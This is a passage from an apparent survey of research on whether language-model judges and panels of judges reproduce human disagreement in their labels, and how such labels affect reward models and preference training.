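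On the high-variance sets, the stated shares were closer to the human shares than the counted answers were in 98.3% of 120 comparisons, which covered every size except the largest. On the random sets, the stated shares were closer in 92.5% of comparisons and better at showing which items divided people in 95%. The counted answers were usually better at identifying the majority label. Researchers who sample a judge several times to make its labels more accurate may therefore be hiding disagreement among people.

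The 98.3% figure overstates the advantage of stated shares because the task in the sampling prompt was to give the majority's label, not to estimate the shares. On an item with a 60/40 split, a model that correctly gave the majority's label in all ten samples would be 0.40 from the human shares, while a model that gave 50% for every item would be only 0.10 away.

A later study avoids this problem in one of its two tests. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries. The survey data came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended, although the model may have seen results from earlier rounds. For the sampling method, they told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant and repeated each question 500 times. With the countries pooled, the total variation distance from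 people's answers averaged 0.52 across the questions when they counted the sampled answers and 0.13 when the model stated the shares itself.

In the other test, 727 Americans rated the morality of actions described in 144 short scenarios, on a scale from −4 to 4. GPT-5's distance was 0.54 when it rated each scenario 500 times and 0.27 when it stated the share of people who would choose each rating. The repeated ratings were the model's own moral judgments, so the comparison again changes the question as well as the method. But it closely matches the choice a developer faces, because a judge normally gives its own verdict.

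Some models did better with a simpler request, in which Dillion and colleagues asked for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings and built a bell-shaped distribution from them, cut off at the ends of the scale. This reduced GPT-3.5's distance from 0.47 to 0.32, but GPT-5's rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30. The method is limited on contested questions because a single bell curve can't represent two opposing camps. If half of the participants chose −3 and half chose 3, the curve would put many people in the middle, which nobody chose.

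### Reasoning before judging

Ni and colleagues expected that reasoning might help a model consider different points of view. They compared each ordinary chat model with a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family that shared its base model and had learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. They also tested the ordinary models with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

On the high-variance sets, the reasoning-trained models were closer to the human shares in only 18% of 50 comparisons, but step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons on these sets and 72% on the random sets. The table shows the distance from the human shares on the high-variance sets, averaged over the five model sizes, with no examples in the prompt. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 1,250 to 2,000 items with several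 human labels each.

| Task | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, step by step | Reasoning-trained | ModernBERT, trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

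The reasoning-trained models did worse on all five tasks than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, but better on four of them than ordinary models that answered directly. Their low win rate therefore seems to come mostly from comparisons with step-by-step reasoning and from prompts with examples, where they did relatively worse.

To explain the result, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way. For example, one post mocked the political left for panicking over a Supreme Court retirement. DeepSeek-R1 typically predicted that no annotator would call a post like this hate speech, because it contains no slurs, profanity or other openly offensive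 language. DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to take into account how people from different backgrounds might read it.

The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, teaches a model to attend to the least disputable part of a prompt. They don't blame reasoning itself, since it helped the ordinary models. They also made the reasoning-trained models think longer by replacing the end of their reasoning with the word "Wait," but this produced no significant change on the high-variance sets.

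This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of training on checkable problems, because only the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 went through that reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the four smaller models by training existing ones to imitate R1's written reasoning. All the models are also from 2024 or early 2025, and later reasoning models were trained differently.

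Results on the random sets suggest that the reasoning-trained models differed mainly in being more confident. On those sets, they came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. This advantage is significant in the paper's table but described as not significant in its text. Confident predictions are usually right when people agree but lead to large errors when they don't.

Confident predictions score especially badly on the high-variance sets. The minority share on every item is at least a third, so a model that always predicted 50% would never be more than 0.167 from the human shares. Every language-model average in the table is worse than that. ModernBERT probably achieved its 0.094 on chatbot preferences by giving middling predictions for every item, since its predictions on the random set had almost no correlation with how divided people were (0.003).

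Selecting items by their observed disagreement adds another bias. If a population splits 80/20 on a label, five annotators will split three to two about a quarter of the time. Such items can enter the high-variance set, where a model that correctly predicts 80/20 looks overconfident.

Wang and colleagues found that explanations made judges more certain. When GPT-4o compared two responses directly, the standard deviation of its verdict on MT-Bench was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one, on a scale where an even split would give 0.5. They suggest that following one line of argument removes the judge's initial uncertainty. They didn't test whether averaging over many separate explanations would restore it.

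This finding is compatible with the benefit that Ni and colleagues found, because the two prompts gave the models different tasks. Explaining which response is better means arguing for one side, but an explanation of how annotators would label a post can include reasons for both labels, which the model can use to estimate the share of annotators who would choose each.

### Larger models and examples

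Model size helped less with matching the spread of human labels than with identifying the majority label. Ni and colleagues compared models across 30 combinations of dataset and prompting method. Larger models tended to identify the majority label better in 87% of these combinations. They tended to come closer to the share of people choosing each label in 70% of combinations on the random sets and 57% on the high-variance sets.

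The researchers also added five labeled examples to the prompt: two items that most annotators labeled positive, two that most labeled negative, and one that divided them. On the random set for hate speech, the examples improved the estimated shares in 80% of comparisons. On HelpSteer2, they made the estimates worse in all 15 comparisons on both sets. Among ordinary models reasoning step by step, the average distance on the high-variance set rose from 0.202 to 0.279, which removed the whole benefit of reasoning. On ambiguous emotion, the examples helped in only 13% of comparisons.

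Ni and colleagues say they can't explain why examples help on some tasks and hurt on others. One possible reason is that annotators judge all hate-speech posts against the same threshold. An example that half of them labeled as hate speech shows the model roughly where that threshold is, and the model can compare the next post with it. Chatbot responses have no common threshold, so a split over two answers to a programming question is little help in predicting how people will divide over two poems. The model may copy the example's percentages anyway. Examples chosen for their similarity to each new pair might work better, but the researchers used the same five throughout.

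### Judges trained to give distributions

A developer with several human labels per item can train a judge to reproduce their shares. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, did this with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their loss combines two parts,

α × KL(human shares, judge's probabilities) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy on the most common label,

and worked best with α around 0.8. The first part is the loss that Suh and colleagues used on survey answers, and the second keeps training stable.

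The training method has a third element because a handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of the true share of people who would choose each answer. At each step, the program searches among distributions close to the observed one for the one that the judge's predictions fit worst, and trains the judge on it. If all the annotators chose A, the search moves some of the weight to answers to which the judge gives low probability, so the target is no longer unanimous.

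The table gives the KL divergence, on new items, from the shares of people who chose each label. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI, to rate summaries from one to five in SummEval, and to state a preference between chatbot responses in MT-Bench. The last row gives the highest KL divergence that a uniform guess could have.

| Judge | SNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
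|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.75 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 2.08 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on most common label | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on shares | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 0.90 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on most common label | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on shares | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Uniform guess, at most | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

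Apart from Llama on SNLI, every untrained judge did worse than a uniform guess on KL divergence, which grows very large when a judge gives almost no probability to an answer that some people chose. If 20% of annotators pick an answer that the judge gives a one-in-a-million probability, that answer alone adds 2.4 to the divergence. The untrained judges' scores therefore reflect extreme confidence more than poor judgment. GPT-4o still agreed with the most common label on 85.5% of SNLI items.

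Training on shares more than halved the divergence on SNLI compared with training on the most common label, without reducing accuracy. The improvement was much smaller on chatbot preferences, and most of it came from the worst-case search rather than the human shares. In a separate test with Qwen, the divergence on MT-Bench was 0.833 after training on the most common label, 0.831 after training on shares without the search, and 0.675 with the search. The shares probably helped less on MT-Bench because some of its pairs have only one annotator, which gives the judge no disagreement to learn from, while SNLI has five annotators per item. Chen and colleagues name the shortage of datasets with several annotations per item as a main limitation of their method.

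Developers who don't want to retrain a judge can instead correct its output, as Kambhatla and colleagues did for survey answers, or change its hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its answer. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes a method of the first kind called NAPHA, by Steindl and colleagues, that adjusts a judge's output toward human soft labels. *Human-Residual Steering* itself changes the hidden states and leaves the model's parameters fixed. Its method first uses known human ratings to find the changes that would bring the judge's distribution closer to the human one, then learns corrections to apply. Unlike a correction based only on the output, this method could in principle correct two items differently even if their output probabilities are identical, because their hidden states can differ.

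### When models hesitate

Models don't always overstate how clear an answer is. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, three annotators with legal training read 220 U.S. Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion interprets the law by its text or its purpose. Each question offered two opposing views and the option "Unknown/Hard to Say." Ten models released in 2026 answered the same questions.

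The researchers sorted the mismatches between models and individual annotators into three types: the model chose the opposite view, the model chose "hard to say" where the annotator took a side, or the model took a side where the annotator chose "hard to say". The second type was the most common for seven of the ten models. For the other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was choosing the opposite view.

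The models answered "hard to say" more often where the annotators disagreed, which is evidence that models don't always pick a side with too much confidence. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested could declare a tie, but it didn't do so more often on pairs that divided annotators. The wording may matter, because "tie" means that two responses are equally good, while "hard to say" also covers a question with good arguments on both sides.

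A model that answers "hard to say" still does not reproduce the division among annotators. If two annotators choose the first view and one chooses the second, "hard to say" is at the maximum total variation distance of 1 from their answers, while the majority view is at ⅓. The option also covers opinions that contain no evidence on a question, so a model may choose it without predicting disagreement. It is more useful for flagging questions that need more human readers than for replacing those readers' answers.

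The paper's second piece of evidence that models detect ambiguity as people do is weaker. Models agreed least with annotators on some of the questions that most divided the annotators. For example, on whether an opinion favors formal or substantive equality, pairs of annotators agreed 50.8% of the time, and models agreed with annotators 48.2% of the time. But agreement with individual annotators has to fall on divisive questions, whether or not the model detects the ambiguity, because when three annotators split two to one, a single answer can match at most two of them.

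To test more directly whether a model can flag contested items, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings for each moral scenario. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the real values and accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much people disagreed. GPT-5 was better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81. Confusing scenarios also produced more varied ratings, so predicting confusion helps to separate ambiguity from differences in values. One set of scenarios, taken from an earlier study, included "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten," and disagreement over its morality may reveal little about anyone's values.

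The models were much worse at predicting their own errors. GPT-5's confidence in its moral rating had almost no correlation with the rating's distance from the human average (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini made slightly larger errors when it was more confident. GPT-5's stated shares, however, were further from people's when it was less confident. A developer could therefore use a judge's estimate of disagreement to choose items for human review, but would need human labels to find the items the judge gets wrong.

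## Whether a panel of judges disagrees as people do

A developer can also put the same item to several different models and count each model's verdict as one vote. If 20 judges split 12 to 8 over a pair of chatbot responses, the developer stores a 60/40 soft label. Unlike a panel of personas, in which one model plays many people, this panel draws on real differences between models, which were trained with different data, raters and policies. The developer hopes these differences will make the judges disagree roughly as people do.

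A panel of language-model judges works only if the judges err in different directions, so that their errors cancel. Critics object that models learn from much the same text by similar methods and therefore make the same mistakes. On contested questions, a panel also misses the spread of human opinion when every judge correctly picks the majority's answer, because the panel is then unanimous while people are divided.

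### Measuring a panel in people

Li and colleagues measure how well a panel matches human opinion by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would match that opinion equally well. Suppose people choose among three answers in the proportions 60/30/10. One person's answer, read as an estimate of those shares, puts 100% on a single option. If the person picks the first answer, the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. For a randomly chosen person, the formula already used for small human samples gives an expected error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

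With m random people, the expected error falls to 0.54/m. A panel's effective size is the number of people whose expected error equals the panel's own:

effective panel size = J / E,

where J is the expected squared error of one random human label and E is the squared error of the panel's vote shares. Over many items, J and E are averages.

| Panel's vote shares | Squared error | Effective size |
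|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 80/15/5 | 0.065 | 8.3 |
| 33/33/33 (uniform guess) | 0.127 | 4.3 |
| 0/100/0 | 0.86 | 0.6 |

The unanimous panel in the first row shows no disagreement, but it is still worth about two people because a random person gives one of the less popular answers 40% of the time. So a score of two is not evidence that a panel divides as people do. The score also depends on how divided people are. If people split 90/5/5, a panel that unanimously picks the most popular answer is worth about 12 people, and a uniform guess is worth about 0.4.

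### What 32 judges recover

Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used items from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels per item. In two of its tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the labeler decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the labeler reads about two events and chooses which of two explanations better accounts for what happened in between. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 items for each task, split about equally among low, medium and high human disagreement. They also had a different panel of 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. Each comment had at least 50 human labels.

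The last column of the table follows from the paper's other figures.

| Task | Effective size of 32 judges | Limit with more judges | Effective size of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| SNLI | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Toxic comments | 1.5 | not reported | 2.4 |

On the language tasks, the 32 judges approximated the human distribution about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did. On MNLI they were only slightly better than a uniform guess.

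More judges of the same kind would add little, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. For a random panel of m judges from the pool, the expected error is

E(m) = c + (w − c)/m,

where w is the average squared error of a single judge and c measures how far two judges' errors overlap. For independently drawn people, c is zero and the error keeps shrinking. On MNLI, the reported results imply that w is about 0.43 and c about 0.19. One judge is then worth about one person, four are worth 1.8 and 32 are worth 2.3, and no number of additional judges would bring the panel above 2.4. This limit assumes that the new judges would resemble the existing ones.

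### Diversity and redundant judges

A panel can be diverse without matching people well. Li and colleagues also counted how many independent patterns the judges' errors formed across the items. By this measure, the panels were as diverse as 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people on the language tasks, nearly twice their effective sizes. The measure doesn't account for the size of the errors or whether they cancel. A judge that answered at random would add a new pattern of errors, but it would also move the panel's distribution of answers away from people's on items where 95% of people agree.

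Li and colleagues compared random panels of equal size and found that on MNLI the more diverse ones almost always matched people better, with rank correlations between diversity and match of 0.96 to 0.98. On AlphaNLI the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42, mostly because some of the more diverse panels had members that individually matched people less well. When the researchers allowed for the average error of each panel's members, the correlations rose to between 0.94 and 0.96.

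Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. They then chose the most diverse panel that was more accurate than the original. Its effective size was 11% to 33% larger than the original's in all eight tests. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong judges were largely redundant because they made the same errors. On MNLI, five judges chosen this way were worth about 2.5 people, more than all 32 together.

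These gains would probably be smaller on new items. The researchers searched thousands of panels and measured the gains on the same items they had used to choose among them, and in some tests accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The method also needs human labels to identify which judges to swap.

Most of these items concern the meaning of sentences, where people disagree mainly because a sentence can be read in more than one way. The toxic comments come closest to a dispute over values, and on them the 32 judges did worse than a uniform guess. This is partly because the sample took equal numbers of comments from five bands of human opinion, ranging from comments few people called toxic to those nearly everyone did. It therefore includes many comments that divided people, and a uniform guess does well on those. But the judges also tended to err in the same direction. Even a majority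 vote of the five most accurate judges agreed with most people on only 68.5% of the comments. Because the panel and the kind of label both changed, the test can't show that disagreement over values caused the poor result.

### The same mistakes across developers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had earlier tested nine models from seven developers on the same three language tasks. This study counts an answer as an error if it differs from the most common human label, and then measures how often judges err on the same items. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

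k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The figure was 2.35 on SNLI, 2.48 on AlphaNLI and 1.99 on pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench. By the same formula, Li and colleagues' 32 newer judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the language tasks.

Using judges from different developers made little difference. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each developer was worth only 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their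 errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI to 1.94.

Saying that nine judges are worth only two votes exaggerates the problem, because people don't pass this test perfectly either. Ten simulated annotators, whose labels Kohli drew from the human shares, were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Their departures from the majority also cluster on the items that divide people. Some of the judges' errors are legitimate minority readings. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer.

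Kohli's comparison of full distributions avoids both problems. On MNLI, the panel's vote shares differed from the human shares by an average total variation distance of 0.266. The distance was 0.192 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.345 on the third where they agreed least. For scale, if nine people were drawn at random from a population split 60/30/10, their vote shares would typically be about 0.17 away from that split.

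### Whether judges and people divide over the same items

Even a panel with the wrong vote shares could be useful if it disagreed on the items that divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give the best evidence that panels can do this. They took yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, including one on whether texts present climate change as a security issue. For each study, 13 models and the three researchers independently labeled 100 texts using the same instructions.

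The models disagreed with each other more on texts that also divided the researchers. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models, which suggests that ambiguity caused much of the disagreement. The result may not apply to disputes over values, which don't come from unclear instructions.

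Kohli found a weaker link on MNLI, with a rank correlation of only 0.30 between disagreement among the judges and disagreement among people. Both results can hold, because models can disagree more on contested texts on average and still poorly predict how much people disagree on any single text. A unanimous panel doesn't reliably indicate human agreement either. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items, and their answer differed from the most common human label on 9% of those.

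### Judges with different priorities

Model judges do disagree about which chatbot response is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that named a winner disagreed with the majority.

To find out why, the researchers asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, humor or caution. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons. The researchers then predicted each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgments to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. For example, Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

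The 85.9% figure overstates how similar the judges are. It covers only comparisons on which both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places, about 22% of the total for judges that disagreed on the winner. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, at 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for the correctness of the final answer. Some of the disagreement over winners therefore probably comes from factual mistakes, from which a developer can learn nothing about differences in human priorities.

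Cao and colleagues compared the judges with seven human raters on 23 pairs, 21 of which had divided the judges. The majority of judges and the majority of raters agreed on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 pairs where most raters favored the same response. The second result is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because many of the pairs had split them 10 to 11, so a single vote decided which response had the majority.

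The raters' votes show more directly that an even split among judges reveals little about people. The following pairs all split the judges 10 to 11.

| Request | Difference between the responses | Raters' votes |
|---|---|---|
| The best home workout | One advises seeing a doctor and a trainer, the other lists exercises | 1–6 |
| Which stand mixer to buy | One is concise, the other is a vivid personal account | 3–3, one abstention |
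| Whether 1 + 1 is 11 | One plays along, the other corrects the sum | 4–1, two abstentions |

On two other pairs that divided the judges, some of the seven raters picked no winner, and the rest all picked the same response. Seven people are too few to measure a split precisely, since an evenly divided population would produce a vote of 6–1 or 7–0 one time in eight. Across the 21 pairs, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time, about as often as they would if people typically split 70/30. The raters were often divided where the judges were. But the researchers picked the pairs by hand and included only two on which the judges agreed, so the results can't be used to estimate how well disagreement among judges predicts disagreement among people.

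### A preference that pooling preserves

Judges can disagree on many individual items and still share a bias that voting doesn't remove. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether to put an advertisement before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Human raters compared the positions two at a time on six criteria, including how naturally the answer read and which version they preferred overall. Eight leading models then made the same comparisons.

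The researchers turned the overall preferences into a score for each of the four positions, with the scores adding up to 1. When the advertisement had no label, the human raters preferred it late in the answer (0.352) to after the answer (0.281). When it had a "sponsored" label, they preferred it after the answer (0.364). Seven of the eight judges preferred it after the answer in both cases, often far more strongly than the raters did. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position 0.688 without the label and 0.846 with it. On individual comparisons, the judges agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, partly because many of their verdicts changed with the order of the two versions. A panel like this looks divided on individual comparisons, but its overall preferences favor one position much more strongly than people's do.

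A majority vote of the eight judges also predicted the raters' choices significantly less accurately than one small model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), trained on other comparisons by the raters. This was true both with and without the label. The raters could choose either version or a tie. The best single judge matched 48.1% of their choices with the label and 50.3% without it. Qwen3-8B matched 40.3% and 36.5% before training, and 50.5% and 55.8% after.

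The trained model had the advantage of learning these raters' habits, including when they called a tie. Without the label, the share of ties it correctly identified rose from 22% to 53%. The comparison therefore shows how much human data can add, but a panel that had learned from the same data might also have done better. LLMAdBench has only one human judgment for each comparison and criterion, so it can show whether judges share the raters' general preferences, but not how people would divide over a particular pair or how much of the trained model's remaining error is disagreement among people.

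## What the missing spread does to AI-made preference labels

When people split 60/40 over two chatbot responses but a judge labels the pair 95/5, a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns a preference about seven times as strong as the one people have. Later training can turn that preference into near-certainty.

### From a batch of labels to a trained model

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of responses to borderline requests, like the one for a video game about overthrowing the government. In every pair, response A complies and response B refuses, and 60% of people prefer A. If p is the share of people who prefer A, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gap g = r_A − r_B gives

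g = log(p / (1 − p)),

so the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that someone prefers A. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5 and a gap of 0.41. A 95/5 split has odds of 19 and a gap of 2.94.

The developer then trains a chat model on these rewards, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting model. If the model starts with even odds, it ends with the label odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, label odds of 1.5 become 2.25, so the model complies 69% of the time, while label odds of 19 become 361, so it complies 99.7% of the time.

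| Labels for the batch | Labels favoring A | Reward gap | Complies, β = 1 | Complies, β = 0.5 | Complies, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random person per pair | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| Majority of five people per pair | 68% | 0.77 | 68% | 82% | 99.95% |
| Judge's probabilities | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| Judge's winner only | 100% | no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

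The first row uses hard labels and still preserves the spread. About 600 of the labels favor A and 400 favor B, and if the pairs are similar enough, the reward model learns that split from the batch. A judge that leans toward A picks it in nearly all 1,000 pairs, so the labels show almost nothing of the minority's preference. Taking a majority vote among people also loses some of the spread. In the last row, no finite reward gap fits the labels perfectly, so the gap the reward model learns depends on when the developer stops training.

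When β is small, even accurate shares don't preserve the spread in a model's replies. Accurate shares still matter because a reward model weighs one quality of a response against others. Suppose it has learned elsewhere that clear writing is worth 1 point of reward, and that rewards add up. With the human labels, a clear refusal scores 0.59 points higher than a muddled reply that complies, but with the judge's labels, the muddled reply scores 1.94 points higher.

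### One reward for people who want different things

Preference labels can match the human split without showing what produced it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 split could come from people who are nearly indifferent, each choosing A 60% of the time, or from two settled groups, with 60% of people always choosing A and 40% always choosing B. If each person labels only one pair, both cases produce the same data. If everyone labeled a second, similar pair, all members of the settled groups would choose the same kind of response again, but only 52% of the nearly indifferent people would.

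What the developer should do depends on whether users are indifferent or belong to groups with settled preferences. Indifferent users lose little with either response. If 60% of users firmly want the model to comply and the rest firmly do not, a model that always complies gives 60% of users the response they want, while one that complies at random 60% of the time gives it to 52%. Copying the spread of preferences in the model's replies therefore satisfies fewer people, although it gives the minority its preferred response some of the time. A model that could tell the groups apart could satisfy everyone, but the labels would have to record who preferred what.

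*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

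Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the others gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, but the labels still split 80/20 against including the information, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

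They also work out what ordinary preference training recovers instead. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the reward model can assign any scores, it ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Under this rule, missing spread can change which response comes first.

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its center. Response A argues for a ban, B sets out both sides, and C declines to answer. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A judge labels every pair 95/5 in favor of the majority's choice.

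| Response | Comparisons won, human labels | Comparisons won, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A, argues for a ban | 60% | 95% |
| B, sets out both sides | 70% | 50% |
| C, declines to answer | 20% | 5% |

B, which everyone ranks first or second, wins under the human labels. The judge identifies the majority preference correctly every time, but its labels make A the winner, even though 40% of people rank A last. Human annotators can also distort the result, since Borda count rewards misreporting. If the 60% who like A best claimed to like B least, A would win under the human labels too.

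Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. They tested this on conversations that annotators had labeled by one of two criteria, helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the model which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop was a correct sign that the input lacked information, in this case the criterion each annotator had used.

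The distributions also helped the reward model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of jailbreaks. Another version of the new method, which scored each response by the low end of its distribution, did so for 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

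This method can find only the disagreement that the labels contain. If one judge labels every pair by the same standard, the data will look as if they came from a population with no hidden context.

Methods that use several rewards have the same weakness. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) builds on an approach that learns a separate reward for each group and then trains the chat model for the worst-off group. That approach works poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* also learns traits that the groups share, which raised win rates by up to 20%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs no information about groups. It learns a set of reward functions that split over each pair in the same proportion as the annotators, so if 60% of annotators prefer A, 60% of the functions would too. If the functions were trained on the judge's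 labels instead, 95% of them would favor A.

### Soft and hard labels in a single round

A developer who uses a judge can at least keep its uncertainty in a soft label. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three sources for such labels: repeated verdicts, a stated number and token probabilities. Researchers use the same three for survey answers.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) includes an early comparison of soft and hard labels. A model read two responses and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and its token probabilities became the soft label. The developers made 182,831 harmlessness labels this way and used human labels only for helpfulness. They report that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but they give no figures for the difference.

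When the judge reasoned step by step before judging, it settled on one answer, and its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. The tighter limit prevents exaggerated rewards by capping the reward gap at 0.41, the value for a 60/40 split. But it adds no information about human opinion. It applies to every pair, so a response that nearly everyone would reject gets the same label as one that divides people.

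*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) made a more controlled comparison by taking its soft and hard labels from the same judge, Google's PaLM 2-L. On popular preference datasets, most of the soft labels fell between 0.95 and 1, where they hardly differ from hard ones. The researchers therefore built new datasets of more closely matched pairs, including one of 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a movie.

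They trained a smaller model on these pairs with three versions of direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO used only the winner. Conservative DPO used the soft label as a target and stopped adjusting the model once its implied preference matched the label. The new method, geometric DPO, converted the label into a weight of 0.9 for a 95/5 label, 0.2 for a 60/40 label and zero for an even split. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's plans to those of two larger models.

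| Method | Use of the label | Wins against PaLM 2-L | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | winner only | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| Conservative DPO | target share | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric DPO | weight | 85.5% | 72.4% |

Conservative DPO predicted the judge's labels on new pairs best of the three, but its plans won least often. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between modeling preferences and writing good text. If the most common kind of response in the training data earns a low reward, a model that matches the data will still produce it.

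The result provides little evidence about which method is best for contested questions. The same judge made the labels and scored the plans, so the winning method was the one that best matched that judge's preferences. The trained models also always gave their most probable output, so the test couldn't detect variety. Geometric DPO doesn't preserve a 60/40 split either, because its loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred response more strongly. The soft label slows the move toward certainty but doesn't stop it.

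### What training experiments have measured

AI-made preference labels work well by the usual measures. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports Lee and colleagues' finding that models trained on AI preferences performed about as well as models trained on human ones at summarization and at helpful and harmless dialogue. This finding doesn't show what happens to minority preferences, because an average win rate can stay the same while a model serves some groups better and others worse.

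There is some evidence that AI labels are more uniform than human ones. In *TaP* (2025), people and models labeled the same 300 prompts, each with two responses. Human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and models agreed with one another more than 90%. Agreement between people and models was around 80% and reached 90% in the best case. *TaP* treats these results as evidence that the models are reliable, but the models could also agree more because their labels reflect a narrower range of opinion.

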